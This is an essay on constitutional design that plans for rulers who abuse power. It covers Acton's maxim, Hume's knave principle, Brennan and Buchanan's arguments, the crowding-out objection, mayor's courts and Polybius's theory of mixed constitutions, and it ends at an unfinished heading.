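# Constitutional design that assumes rulers will abuse power

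## What it means to assume that rulers will abuse power

A constitution is the set of rules that creates a government's offices, defines what each may do, and settles how people enter and leave them. Many writers on government have argued that its drafters should plan for rulers who will abuse their power, whatever their current rulers are like. This approach can be called worst-case design. It means choosing constitutional rules by how they perform under a self-interested or malicious ruler, without claiming that most rulers are like that. Its best-known slogan comes from a private letter that the English historian Lord Acton wrote to Mandell Creighton on 5 April 1887, although Acton's subject there was the writing of history.

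### Acton's letter to Creighton

Creighton, a Cambridge professor of ecclesiastical history, edited the new *English Historical Review* and had invited Acton to review two volumes of his own *History of the Papacy*. Acton, a Roman Catholic and a liberal, sent in a harsh review. *Acton on Moral Judgements in History* (1907) records that he called it "the work of an enemy" in his covering letter. The two men then argued about it by post.

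Creighton had described the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened. Acton objected that these popes had set up a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws. Their underlying disagreement was about method. Creighton thought historians should make some allowance for people in authority, but Acton, in *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, refused to start from a "favourable presumption that they did no wrong". He wrote that any presumption should run against holders of power and grow with the power they held, and went on to say that "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

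People who repeat Acton's line that "power tends to corrupt" often drop "tends to". Dictionary.com's *Power tends to corrupt; absolute power corrupts absolutely* gives "power corrupts" as one of the common short forms, and even Liberty Fund's *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, the web page that introduces the letters, quotes it that way. The missing words matter because a tendency allows for a decent king. Acton himself took little care to allow for one, though, so the short form distorts his opinion less than his wording. He wrote without qualification that absolute power corrupts absolutely, added that "great men are almost always bad men", and went on to speak of "the tendency or the certainty of corruption by authority".

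Acton proposed his dictum that power tends to corrupt as a rule for historians. An essay from the Acton Institute (2017) calls it a canon of historical criticism, though people now cite it mostly about politics. Acton gave his reason in the preceding sentence: "Historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility." No court could try a pope or a king, so historians should at least convict him afterwards. This is a weak remedy, because the verdict comes when the ruler is dead, compensates nobody, and deters only rulers who worry about their standing with scholars. Historians also did not want the job, and the profession settled for impartiality. A constitution is an attempt to supply the missing legal responsibility by making rulers answer to somebody while they are still in office.

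Creighton conceded in his reply of 9 April that the morality of men in power is "almost always lower than the morality of the mass of men". But he saw them as men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power" and constrained by the institutions they represented. The politician John Bright had told him over dinner that if the people knew what statesmen were like, they would hang them all. Creighton asked Acton whether hanging every statesman in Europe would improve matters.

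In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, the historian Herbert Butterfield (1931) observed that if power corrupts, that fact might excuse a historical figure as easily as condemn him. Napoleon had no government, law or police above him, and none of us can be sure that we would have behaved better in his place. This makes it awkward for historians to assign blame, but it is useful to people drafting a constitution because it shifts attention from the ruler's guilt to the ruler's position, which rules can change.

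### Three claims in one sentence

People who quote Acton's maxim about power may mean that holding office makes people worse (the corruption claim), that office attracts the wrong people to begin with (the selection claim), or that drafters should write rules as if one or the other were true (the design claim). The first two are factual claims that evidence could count against, while the third is advice.

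John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), gave a careful version of the claim that power corrupts. He thought little of the usual arguments for a second chamber of parliament. The one he took seriously was "the evil effect produced upon the mind of any holder of power" by having only oneself to consult, which he applied to assemblies as well as individuals. In his account, the Romans had two consuls so that neither would hold undivided power even for a year. On this view, the damage comes from holding power alone, and a colleague with an equal say would prevent much of it. Psychological research supports a weaker claim. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis with 269,534 participants, links power to bolder and less inhibited behaviour. Its lead author, Tyler Sabey, says in the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people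 bolder* (2026) that power magnifies good traits as well as bad ones. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) found no significant overall effect of a temporary feeling of power on helping others.

The evidence on the selection claim is mixed. In *Too honest and humble to run for office?*, Van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. They measured honesty-humility, a personality trait made up of sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. People low in the trait were more likely to have thought about running for office, to consider themselves qualified, to say they had been invited to run, and to have run. The predicted chance of having run fell from 21 per cent at the bottom of the scale to 2 per cent at the top, but the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles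 was about 3 percentage points.

Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, found much more favorable results in Finland. They took the ability and personality tests that the Finnish Defence Forces give to conscripts, at an age when hardly anyone has a political career, and matched them to registers of local candidates from 1996 to 2017. On traits that included honesty, losing candidates scored better than the general male population, and winners scored better still. The tests cover only men, and Finland may not be typical. Still, the two studies together make it hard to defend the claim that politics, as a general law, attracts dishonest people.

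The right remedy also depends on whether office corrupts people or attracts dishonest ones. Sharing the office or shortening terms helps if office corrupts. But if it attracts dishonest people, a shorter term may only bring in the next one sooner, and it makes more sense to reduce what a dishonest person could gain by winning.

In his chapter *Ought Pledges to Be Required from Members of Parliament?*, Mill says that constitutional government requires the assumption that holders of political power will abuse it for their own purposes. The reason is "not because it always is so", but because things naturally tend that way and free institutions exist to guard against the tendency. Here he was writing about voters, who might reduce their representative to a mouthpiece. He hoped they would not, but wanted the same precautions "as if it were certain" that they would. Like David Hume's earlier maxim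 that one should suppose every man a knave when designing a government, this is a rule of precaution and implies no low opinion of anyone in particular.

Assuming that rulers will abuse power can make sense even if most of them would not. Suppose that holding office does not change people, that officeholders are no worse than their neighbours, and that one person in twenty would seriously abuse an unchecked office. If twenty people hold it in turn, and each is an independent draw, the chance that at least one of them abuses it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The drafters cannot know who that will be, since their rules will outlast everyone they have met. The decency of the other holders does not make up for the harm if an abuser uses his turn to rewrite the rules for whoever comes next.

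The argument for assuming that rulers will abuse power holds only if abuse does serious harm, drafters cannot identify abusers beforehand, and the precautions do less harm than they prevent. The last condition is the easiest to dispute.

### What each device would change in one village

In the 1960s the mayor of Monroeville, Ohio, presided over the village council, broke its ties, supervised village affairs, accounted for the finances and appointed the chief of police. He also sat as judge in traffic and ordinance cases. Each year from 1964 to 1968, the fines, costs and fees from his court supplied between 37 and 51 per cent of the village's income. The police chief testified that, whenever he had a choice, he charged suspects under a village ordinance rather than state law. Fines in ordinance cases went to the village treasury, while those in state cases went to the county.

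In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that a motorist whom the mayor had fined $50 on each of two charges had not had an impartial judge. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, did not require proof that the mayor was corrupt. Under a test from a 1927 case, it was enough that the mayor's situation held a "possible temptation to the average man" to convict on weaker evidence than the law requires. The village argued that the motorist could have had a fresh trial in a higher court, but Brennan answered that the prospect of reversal did not reduce the mayor's incentive to convict.

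Justice White argued in dissent that the ruling made sense only if every mayor-judge would disregard his oath, or if enough of them would to justify a blanket rule. He assumed neither and would have decided each case individually. Many people share his discomfort with worst-case design. But Brennan's test requires only a temptation strong enough to influence an ordinary person, not an assumption about how mayors in fact behave. This matters because a defendant can seldom show what went on in a particular judge's mind.

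Ohio still had about 274 mayor's courts in 2024, according to *His Honor, the Mayor* (Miller, 2025). Craig Oldiges, the mayor of Minster, who hears perhaps 15 to 20 cases a year, told Miller that "it's not about making money". He may well be right. A drafter who assumes that rulers will abuse power can accept his account and still consider what a later mayor could do with the same powers.

A mayor could have everything the Monroeville mayor had and also sole control of the budget. Economists use the term "rents" for whatever he takes from his office at the residents' expense, whether money, favours or power. The mayor in the 1927 case, from the village of North College Hill, received $696.35 in fees and costs from the people he tried, on top of his salary, which is a rent in its simplest form. Monroeville's mayor had no such direct stake, but a full treasury is useful to a politician, and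 quietly dropping a friend's ticket would also count as a rent.

If a village had a constitution, such as a charter that the mayor could not amend alone, residents could point to orders that exceeded his authority. This would not help them much if the mayor still decided whether he had exceeded his authority.

Under a mixed constitution the one, the few and the many each hold a share of power, so that each social element restrains the others. The mayor might need the consent of a council of landowners and of an assembly of all residents before he raised a fine or spent the proceeds. These groups can restrain him because they carry weight in village life. Mill doubted that a chamber without the backing of such a group could resist one that had it, and he expected the House of Lords to be of little use as a check in a really democratic society.

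Separation of powers, usually associated with Montesquieu and James Madison, divides power by task, giving lawmaking, execution and judging to different bodies with different members. The council would write the ordinances and the budget, the mayor would run the police, and a judge independent of both would hear the cases. Xenia, another Ohio town, had partly separated these powers by the 1920s. Its mayor acted as a judge, but he was only one of five commissioners who made the laws, and the commission shared executive power with a city manager. The Supreme Court decided in 1928 that his link to the town's finances was too remote to presume bias.

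A mayor who no longer controls the court or the budget still commands the police and can send them after an opponent. Checks and balances are powers that let one body block, review or punish another, such as a veto, judicial review or impeachment. With these powers, the judge could release the opponent, the council could audit the police or remove the mayor, and the mayor could veto a spiteful ordinance.

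Mill argued that when each body has powers as strong as the others', government can continue only if all of them refrain from using their extreme powers unless provoked. A constitution written for bad rulers therefore still relies on some restraint from officeholders, and it is not clear that any design could do without it entirely.

### The question about AI-augmented individuals

The mayor in these examples needs officers to make the arrests, a clerk to keep the accounts and somebody to collect the fines, and most of the devices work partly because he depends on these people. An AI-augmented individual is a person who uses AI systems to multiply their power to plan, produce, persuade or enforce. The term covers people who direct a workforce of AI agents (software that carries out tasks on their behalf) and people whose own cognition AI enhances, through an implant or constant assistance.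 Such a person might or might not hold public office.

The case for checking rulers applies to augmented people as it does to everyone else, because greater ability can serve a selfish purpose as well as a generous one. Mill rejected a version of the hope that a sufficiently able ruler would need no checks. In the chapter included in *Selections from Considerations on Representative Government*, he called the common saying that a good despot would provide the best government "a radical and most pernicious misconception of what good government is". It is still unclear whether existing precautions would restrain a person who needs little human help to plan, produce, persuade and enforce, and, if they would not, which institutions could.

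## Why plan for the worst ruler, and what that costs

### Hume's maxim

The Scottish philosopher David Hume took from earlier political writers the maxim that constitutional designers should assume everyone in government is a knave who pursues only private interest. The designers then arrange the checks so that this pursuit also serves the public. Hume tried to justify the maxim in "Of the Independency of Parliament" (*Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, 1742), an essay about whether the Crown had too much influence over the House of Commons. He thought that citizens who have to rely on their rulers' good will have "no security at all".

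Hume accepted the maxim while admitting that it was "false in fact". He thought people more honest in private life than in public life, because in private they care about their honour. A man who cheats his neighbour loses the respect of those around him, but if he cheats for his party, he keeps its approval and soon learns to despise its opponents' complaints. Hume added that assemblies decide by majority, so if self-interest moves 51 members of a senate of 100, the senate acts as though none of its members cared about the public.

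Hume's argument works well for parties and assemblies, which were his subject. It applies less clearly to a single ruler, although a president with a loyal party may hear as little criticism as any backbencher. The argument also gives a reason to expect bad behaviour fairly often, so a drafter who thinks bad rulers are rare needs a different reason to plan for them.

### Why rare bad rulers count for so much

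In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan begin with a customer who pays a builder in advance for a house. The customer asks about the builder's reputation and would not hire him if he seemed dishonest. Yet the contract treats the builder as a rogue, because it has to cover the case where he turns out to be one. Whether the contract is worth the lawyer's fee is a separate question that depends on the costs.

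The builder's contract shows why drafters think about bad rulers. To work out how much weight to give them, Brennan and Buchanan used the example of monopoly. Suppose that half of all monopolists charge the price that maximises their profit, while the other half charge the competitive price out of public spirit. The best single prediction of a monopolist's price is halfway between the two. But if demand follows a straight line, the loss to society grows with the square of the gap between actual and competitive output. A monopolist who charged the halfway price would therefore do a quarter of the harm that a profit-maximiser does. The actual average is half, because half of the monopolists do the full harm and the rest do none.

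Estimates of the cost of monopoly based on average behaviour would thus be wrong by a factor of two. To get the right answer from one imaginary monopolist, we would have to assume he goes about 71 per cent (the square root of one half) of the way to full exploitation.

Brennan and Buchanan extended this reasoning to rulers. If harm grows faster than a ruler's badness, an unusually bad ruler does more damage than an equally unusual good one can offset, so drafters should assume rulers will behave worse than the average they observe. This holds even if citizens don't dislike risk. It stops short of Hume's maxim, since the imaginary monopolist is worse than average but not a complete knave. Brennan and Buchanan placed the right assumption only "somewhat closer to the worst-case pole".

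The argument depends largely on whether political harm really accelerates in this way. In the monopoly case, the acceleration follows from the geometry of the demand curve, and Brennan and Buchanan applied it to politics by treating institutions as means of providing goods and services. Accelerating harm seems plausible for a ruler who can cancel elections or start a war, but it is less obvious for petty corruption, where an official who takes twice as many bribes may do roughly twice the damage. Brian Kogelmann, in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice* (2015), rejects the argument from accelerating harm, along with every other existing defence of assuming self-interest in constitutional design.

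### An invented example

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose one ruler in twenty is bad. With broad discretion, a good ruler's term is worth +10 and a bad ruler's −100. Under constraint, a good ruler's term is worth only +6, because the rules also prevent some useful acts, and a bad ruler's is worth −10.

| | Good ruler | Bad ruler | Average with 5% bad rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
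| Broad discretion | +10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Constraint | +6 | −10 | 5.2 |

The constraint makes things worse in nineteen terms out of twenty, but its average result is still better. The average is 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2 with the constraint and 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 with discretion. If p is the share of bad rulers, the two averages are equal when 10 − 110p = 6 − 16p, which gives p = 4/94, or about 4.3 per cent. Below that share, discretion is better on average.

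Nobody can measure the share of bad rulers to within a percentage point, so a drafter will probably get it wrong. But constraining good rulers unnecessarily does less harm than giving bad ones discretion. If no rulers are bad, constraint loses 4 points a term compared with discretion. If 20 per cent are bad, discretion averages −12 and constraint 2.8, a difference of almost 15 points.

Rules that restrain bad rulers can also keep good ones from doing good, which is easy to overlook when the subject is tyranny. Brennan and Buchanan illustrated this with the balanced-budget amendment that Americans debated in the early 1980s. Such a rule might stop politicians from running up deficits for their own advantage, but it might also stop far-sighted ones from steadying the economy. They conceded that their assumption of self-interest was "not innocent", since it strengthens the case for giving politicians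 less discretion.

### Whether constraints make rulers worse

The example assumes that the share of bad rulers stays the same whatever the rules. The economist Bruno Frey disagrees. In *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*, Frey (2002) argues that distrustful laws risk destroying citizens' and politicians' positive attitude towards the state. An official who used to behave well because he thought it right may come to do so only because he has to, and then he has less reason to behave well where the rules do not reach.

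*Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) takes its psychology from research on rewards. People who feel that someone else controls their behaviour tend to lose their own motivation, because the control makes it unnecessary. People also lose motivation when others don't acknowledge it. For example, a guest who offered to pay for dinner at a friend's house would damage the friendship that led to the invitation.

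The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, in *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, a chapter of his book *The Constitution of Risk*, describes how heavy penalties could have the same effect on officials. The penalties may suggest to them that their colleagues are cheating, and people who are honest only as long as others are will then stop. Monitoring may also change who wants to hold office, because public-spirited people dislike working under suspicion, while knaves may accept it as part of the job. A constitution designed for knaves could therefore fill the government with them, even if it changed nobody's character.

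The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of institutional design around this worry. In "Institutional Design and Rational Choice", he recommends designing for people who are already inclined to comply, and treating knaves as exceptions. Designers would begin with screens, which affect who gets an office and what options the holder has. They would then add sanctions, starting with ones that honest people can accept without resentment, and reserve harsher penalties for officials who ignored the mild ones.

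In the invented example, suppose the constraint itself raises the share of bad rulers from 5 to 15 per cent. The constraint's average then falls to 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 10 = 3.6, below discretion's average, which is still 4.5. A rise to 9.4 per cent would be enough to cancel the constraint's advantage.

But this result depends on bad rulers being rare to begin with. If 10 per cent of rulers would be bad under discretion, discretion averages −1, and the constraint would have to raise the share of bad rulers to almost 44 per cent before it did worse. So crowding out is a serious objection to constraining a mostly decent political class, but a much weaker one where bad rulers are already common.

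There is little direct evidence on whether checks have this effect on rulers. Frey and colleagues studied Swiss taxpayers instead, comparing the share of income they concealed in different cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the cantons with the most direct democracy, that share was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, after allowing for audits, penalties and tax rates. It was 4 points above the average in the purely representative cantons. Frey and colleagues attribute the difference to civic virtue, which they think grows when a constitution trusts citizens with decisions.

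The claim about taxpayers, even if right, does not show that politicians respond to checks by behaving worse. Referendums and initiatives are also checks on politicians, because they let voters overrule the legislature. The Swiss figures fit at least as well with the view that a constitution should trust citizens and constrain rulers. Frey himself wants a constitution that is strict enough to deter exploitation but also conveys trust to citizens and politicians.

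In a laboratory experiment by Bohnet, Frey and Steffen Huck, people kept their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between. Weak enforcement encouraged trustworthiness, moderate enforcement undermined it, and strong enforcement made people perform anyway. Officials may not react as the participants did, but if they do, moderate checks would be the worst choice. Frey and Reto Jegen's survey of the wider research found evidence both of crowding out and of the opposite effect, in which outside intervention strengthens people's own motives.

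Brennan and Buchanan gave a reason to expect this opposite effect. In their imagined game, a player gains one dollar by exploiting a cooperative partner, but loses twenty by cooperating with a selfish one. A player who cares slightly about his partner, valuing the partner's dollar at ten cents, would like to cooperate, but will do so only if he expects about 90 per cent of the people he meets to cooperate too. A few knaves can therefore make everybody act like a knave in self-defence, and rules that restrain those few would make it safer for the rest to cooperate.

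### Who writes and enforces the rules

Crowding out matters more if a constitution needs some honest people to work. Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better than One?*, argue that Buchanan's constitution needs them and Hume's does not, although economists often treat Hume as Buchanan's forerunner.

Buchanan liked to compare constitutional limits to a muzzle on a pet tiger. Richard Musgrave, an economist with more faith in government, answered that he might want the tiger to eat the grass. Unlike a muzzle, which works whatever the tiger is like, a constitutional rule works only if somebody enforces it. Farrant and Paganelli ask why a knave would write a rule against himself, and why another knave would enforce it. They conclude that Buchanan assumed people were selfish in everyday politics but public-spirited at the founding. Buchanan and Brennan also hoped that a new "civic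 religion" would spread scepticism about government, which is hard to reconcile with relying entirely on self-interest.

On their reading, Hume's account of the British constitution relied on knaves throughout. The constitution grew out of centuries of bargaining among rival groups, without a designer, and self-interest also kept it in place. As Hume described it, the Commons controlled the money and could have stripped the Crown of its powers one after another. It held back because the Crown had offices to give away, and most members gained more by keeping the arrangement than by enlarging the power of the House. Hume defended this patronage, though not outright bribery, against critics who called it corruption.

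Farrant and Paganelli have found a real difference, but they overstate it. Hume wrote that the Crown could command the House "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part" of it, so his balance also needed some members whose votes the Crown could not buy. A constitution that nobody wrote also gives little help to people who have to write one. Still, Farrant and Paganelli's question about the muzzle is a good test of any worst-case design. Drafters should be able to name the people who would enforce each rule and explain why those people would do it.

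### Precautions that create their own risks

A precaution can also do harm even if rulers are no worse than before. Vermeule traces this objection to the American founders, especially Alexander Hamilton. Opponents of the proposed US Constitution wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime, because a ruler could use one to seize power. Hamilton answered that the ban would invite foreign invasion, and that an invader would destroy liberty as surely as a tyrant at home. He also doubted that a ban would hold. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had both raised forces when they faced insurrections, and he expected the national government to do the same even if the Constitution forbade it.

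Paralysis may be a greater danger. Suppose that drafters who fear a dictator give several bodies a veto over new laws. This might work well for decades, until a crisis comes, nobody can pass the necessary reforms, and the public turns to a leader who promises to remove the vetoes. Vermeule cites supporting research on Latin American presidential systems, but acknowledges that the political scientist José Antonio Cheibub disputes it. Cheibub argues that presidential systems are more prone to dictatorship because unstable countries are more likely to adopt them.

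In the invented example, if 5 per cent of rulers are bad, the constraint loses its advantage over discretion once it carries a 0.7 per cent chance per term of a breakdown worth −100. If 10 per cent are bad, that chance would have to be about 5 per cent.

Vermeule concludes that drafters should weigh all the risks, including those the precautions create, and should consider whether a court could deal with abuses as they arise. The US Supreme Court has used both blanket precautions and case-by-case review. In 1972 it disqualified the mayor of Monroeville as a judge without asking whether he was biased. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), it refused to apply a similar blanket rule to a board of physicians that investigated doctors for misconduct and then judged them, so a doctor who objects to such a board has to show bias in his own case. So many American agencies combine these functions that a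 ban would have disrupted much of the government.

Remedies after the event do not help if the abuser can disable them. Vermeule acknowledges this argument in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, with an example from Plutarch. After the Romans expelled their kings, the consul Publicola passed a law that let anyone kill a would-be tyrant without trial, provided the killer could prove the plot afterwards. He reasoned that a successful plotter would soon be too powerful to put on trial. Such a precaution can also be dangerous, since an innocent man would be dead before anyone examined the proof.

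This suggests that strict rules set in advance generally make most sense for powers a ruler could use to escape correction, such as control of the army, the courts or the electoral rolls. They make less sense for a licensing board, because a court can reverse its decisions the next year.

### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are factual, though good data are hard to find. Researchers could compare who stands for office before and after a government tightens its ethics rules, to see whether honest candidates drop out. They could also compare how officials behave in matters the new rules do not cover. It is harder to test whether vetoes make dictatorship more likely, because countries do not choose their constitutions at random.

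More data would not settle how much weight to give an unlikely catastrophe. In his review *A Fox in the Hedges*, Jonathan Turley objects that Vermeule is vague about this weight. Turley argues that if the growth of executive power threatens the constitutional system itself, the flexible approach Vermeule calls optimal may not be. The criticism is fair, although Turley's own conclusion depends on how likely that threat is.

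Drafters may have no idea how many rulers will be bad. Vermeule notes that they might then ignore probabilities and choose the arrangement with the least bad worst outcome, a rule decision theorists call maximin. In the invented example, this rule favours constraint, whose worst outcome is −10 rather than −100. But he also points out that maximin gives no clear guidance if the precaution could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. If constraint carries any chance of a breakdown worth −100, both arrangements have the same worst outcome, and drafters still have to estimate how likely each one is to produce it.

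## Mixed constitutions and the ancient theory of how governments decay

The Greek writers who first compared constitutions thought that the share of bad rulers grows over time, though a drafter may treat it as constant. They believed that a government often begins with people who rule well and later goes wrong because of a flaw in its own form. Several of them recommended a mixed constitution as the remedy.

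### Plato and Aristotle

By the late fifth century BC the historian Herodotus had sorted governments into rule by one person, by a few and by the many. *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change* (Lane, 2026) describes how Plato and Aristotle built on this scheme. In Book VIII of Plato's *Republic*, a city governed by its wisest members decays in four steps. Men who love honour and victory replace the wise, and the rich then replace them. The poor overthrow the rich and set up a democracy, which a popular leader turns into a tyranny.

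In Plato's account, what a government values most tends to ruin it. The oligarchs' greed produces a class of bankrupt people who hate them. The democrats' love of freedom makes them unwilling to obey anybody, and eventually they want a protector. Plato modelled the honour-loving city on Sparta, whose citizens despised money in public and, he thought, longed for gold and silver in secret.

In a later dialogue, the *Laws*, Plato recommended mixing monarchy and democracy. According to Xavier Márquez's *Mixed Constitutions vs. Mixed Economies (or, Ancient and Modern Liberalisms)* (2012), monarchy, as in Persia, was supposed to teach people to obey and so to fight together, but too much of it destroyed the affection between rulers and subjects and kept useful information from reaching the top. Democracy, as in Athens, encouraged affection and let information flow, but too much of it left citizens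 unable to defer to experts or coordinate their defence. Lane compares this kind of mixing to cake batter. Plato wanted to moderate the whole city rather than set one part of it to watch another.

Aristotle classified governments by whose good the rulers served. Kingship, aristocracy and "polity" served everybody, while tyranny, oligarchy and democracy (a pejorative term in this scheme) served only the rulers. For most cities he recommended a constitution under which the majority of citizens and officeholders are neither rich nor poor. Such people are much alike, so they have less reason to form hostile factions.

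Aristotle distinguished this "middle" constitution from a mixed one, which combines the institutions of oligarchy and democracy. For example, a city might fine the rich and the poor for different failures, to give both groups a reason to take part in public life. He thought a mixture had succeeded if people could describe it as both a democracy and an oligarchy.

A drafter can copy a schedule of fines more easily than they can reproduce a large middle class, which depends on how property is distributed. Aristotle had seen land in Sparta pass into the hands of a few.

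### Polybius's cycle

Polybius was a politician from the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities. The Romans detained him in Italy for sixteen years after they defeated Macedon in 168 BC, and he used the time to work out how they had conquered nearly the whole known world in less than 53 years. He gave much of the credit to their constitution. Book VI of his *The Histories* (Loeb translation, 1923) sets out his theory of how governments decay and his account of Rome.

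Polybius's story starts after a flood or famine has wiped out civilisation. The survivors herd together like animals and follow the strongest and bravest man, whose power extends as far as his strength. Polybius calls this monarchy. In time, when a grown child mistreats the parents who raised him, the neighbours resent his ingratitude because they can imagine the same happening to them. People form an idea of justice from such reactions. If the strong man follows this idea when he rewards and punishes, his subjects begin to obey him because they approve of him. He has become a king, and they will defend him even when he is old and feeble.

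The people then keep the office in his family, expecting children raised by such a man to share his principles. The early kings had built walls and acquired land because their subjects needed safety and food, and they ate and dressed much like everyone else. Their heirs inherit safety and more than they need, so they give way to their appetites. They insist on special clothes and elaborate meals, and will not accept refusal from anyone they desire. Their subjects come to envy and then hate them, and the kingship becomes a tyranny.

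According to Polybius, the noblest and bravest men start the conspiracies because they are the least able to tolerate a prince's insolence. The common people join them and afterwards, out of gratitude, hand them the government. These aristocrats rule well. Their sons, however, grow up surrounded by their fathers' authority and have never known misfortune or lived among equals who speak their minds. They turn to profiteering, drink and rape. Anyone who dares to attack these oligarchs has the support of the whole populace.

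After killing or banishing the oligarchs, the people trust only themselves, because they still remember the tyrants and have just seen what a select few can become. Their democracy stays healthy while some citizens can remember the oligarchy. By the time the founders' grandchildren grow up, equality and free speech have come to seem ordinary, and rich men in particular want pre-eminence. If they cannot win it on merit, they spend their estates on bribes, and the voters get used to living at other people's expense. Eventually a bold leader who is too poor to buy his way into office turns these voters to violence. They massacre, banish and plunder until they are savages again and find a new master.

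In this account, security corrupts people more than power does. The first king had to earn the obedience that his grandson, holding the same office, takes for granted. In an earlier post, *Polybius and the Dialectic of Forgetting* (2010), Márquez identifies forgetting as the other cause of decay. The people who overthrow a bad government know from experience why its abuses were intolerable, but they cannot pass that knowledge on to children who grow up safe.

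The fixed order of the stages is easier to attack. In 404 BC Athens went from democracy to the oligarchy of the Thirty, the reverse of the order Polybius gives. Polybius admitted that he was simplifying Plato, and Márquez defends the cycle as a model in the economist's sense, a deliberately simplified account of incentives. This defence works well for the behaviour of heirs but less well for the sequence, since gratitude is a weak reason for people who have removed a tyrant to choose a group of nobles over a better king.

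The classicist Frank Walbank (1998), in *A Greek Looks at Rome*, notes a different gap in Polybius's theory, which Wilfried Nippel had pointed out. In Polybius the people overthrow every corrupt government because of its rulers' morals, whereas Aristotle attributes constitutional change to shifts in the balance of strength between social groups. Polybius's cycle therefore doesn't account for the effect of a group becoming richer or better armed.

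### How the mixture was meant to work

Polybius compared the vice of each simple government to rust in iron or woodworm in timber, which destroy the material even without outside damage. He credited Lycurgus, Sparta's legendary lawgiver, with foreseeing this and combining all three forms. The Spartan kings avoided arrogance because they feared the commons, a check that a tyrant's pampered heirs had lacked. The commons respected the kings because they feared the elders, who Polybius expected would always side with justice.

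He thought Rome had reached the same result by trial and error. Its two consuls held office for a year. Senators were former high officials and served for life. The people voted in assemblies and had their own officials, the tribunes, any one of whom could stop the Senate from acting.

| | What they controlled | What they needed from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Consuls | Command in war, the levying of troops and spending on campaign; at Rome, summoning the assemblies and carrying out decrees | From the Senate, food, clothing and pay for the army, longer commands and money for triumphs; from the people, approval of peace terms and of their own conduct in office |
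| Senate | The treasury, public works, embassies and the investigation of grave crimes in Italy | From the people, confirmation of inquiries into capital crimes, restraint by the tribunes and votes against laws that would reduce its privileges; from the consuls, execution of its decrees |
| People | Elections, laws, treaties, war and peace, and trials on capital charges | From the Senate, leniency over public contracts and fair judges in large civil cases; from the consuls, decent treatment on campaign |

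A consul in the field looked like a king, since he could punish anyone under his command and spend what he liked. But his campaign would stop if the Senate was slow to send grain, and the Senate could replace him when his year ended.

The Senate's influence over the people depended heavily on money. Polybius says that almost everyone had an interest in the contracts for public buildings, harbours, mines and land, as a buyer, partner or guarantor. The Senate could extend a deadline or release a contractor from an impossible job, so people were reluctant to oppose it. Hume later defended the Crown's patronage with similar reasoning.

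Polybius expected the three elements to cooperate when a foreign enemy threatened them all. In peace and prosperity, one of them might grow arrogant and try to dominate, but the other two could block it. Each would hold back because it expected the others to block it.

The three elements were less distinct than this suggests. A consul usually came from a senatorial family and spent the rest of his life in the Senate, so the monarchic element had much in common with the aristocratic one. Lane observes that Polybius also passed over voting rules that favoured the wealthy. Among modern scholars, Claude Nicolet argued that the constitution Polybius admired was really an aristocracy, while Fergus Millar thought that Rome deserved serious consideration as a type of democracy. Polybius himself wrote that not even a Roman could say for certain whether it was a monarchy, an aristocracy or a democracy.

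### Whether the cycle and the mixture are consistent

Polybius also predicted that the Roman constitution would decay. When a state has no rivals left, he wrote, its citizens live more extravagantly and compete more fiercely for office. The people resent the greedy politicians and listen to the ones who flatter them, until they no longer accept even equality with their leaders. Polybius expected the result to be mob rule, though the people would call it freedom and democracy.

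Scholars have argued since the nineteenth century about how this prediction fits with Polybius's praise of the mixed constitution. In 1857 Paul La-Roche attributed the contradictions to Polybius's habit of hesitating between opposite principles. In 1902 Otto Cuntz proposed that Polybius had revised the book after the upheavals of 133 BC shook his confidence in Rome. L. Zancan replied in 1936 that Polybius had never considered the mixture immortal, only more durable than the simple forms. Zancan instead saw a contradiction between the idea of a final decline and a cycle that returns to its starting point.

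Walbank defended the idea of two drafts in *Polybius on the Roman Constitution* (1943). One of his main clues was Polybius's use of the Greek word *monarchos*. In the passage on the cycle, it can mean the primitive strong man who rules before there are kings, but elsewhere it normally means a tyrant and occasionally any monarch. Walbank concluded that Polybius had inserted the cycle into an existing account of the mixed constitution.

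By 1998 Walbank regarded his 1943 article as superseded and saw nothing in Book VI that Polybius could not have written by 150 BC. He now described the mixed constitution as a brake on the cycle, and Lane likewise calls it a temporary halt. The text supports this reading well, because Polybius says that Carthage's constitution was also mixed and had already begun to decline when Hannibal fought Rome. The people there had gained the most say in public deliberation, while at Rome the Senate still had it.

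Walbank still could not reconcile the cycle with Polybius's other picture, in which a state grows, reaches its prime and decays like a living thing, because a cycle has no prime. Polybius presumably used his chapters on Rome's early history, which ran to about 450 BC, to explain how Rome had left the cycle, but only scraps of them survive.

Polybius first says that when prosperity makes one element of the constitution insolent, the others will restrain it, but near the end of the book he says that prosperity ruins the state anyway. Walbank argued in 1943 that the earlier passage describes the constitution in its prime. That removes the contradiction, but it does not explain why the restraints stop working, which is a more serious difficulty for anyone drafting a constitution.

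Polybius's remark about flattery suggests a reason. Three elements can restrain each other only while two of them are willing to resist the third. A consul or nobleman who wins the people's loyalty and leads them against the Senate combines two elements that were supposed to restrain each other.

### Cicero and Machiavelli

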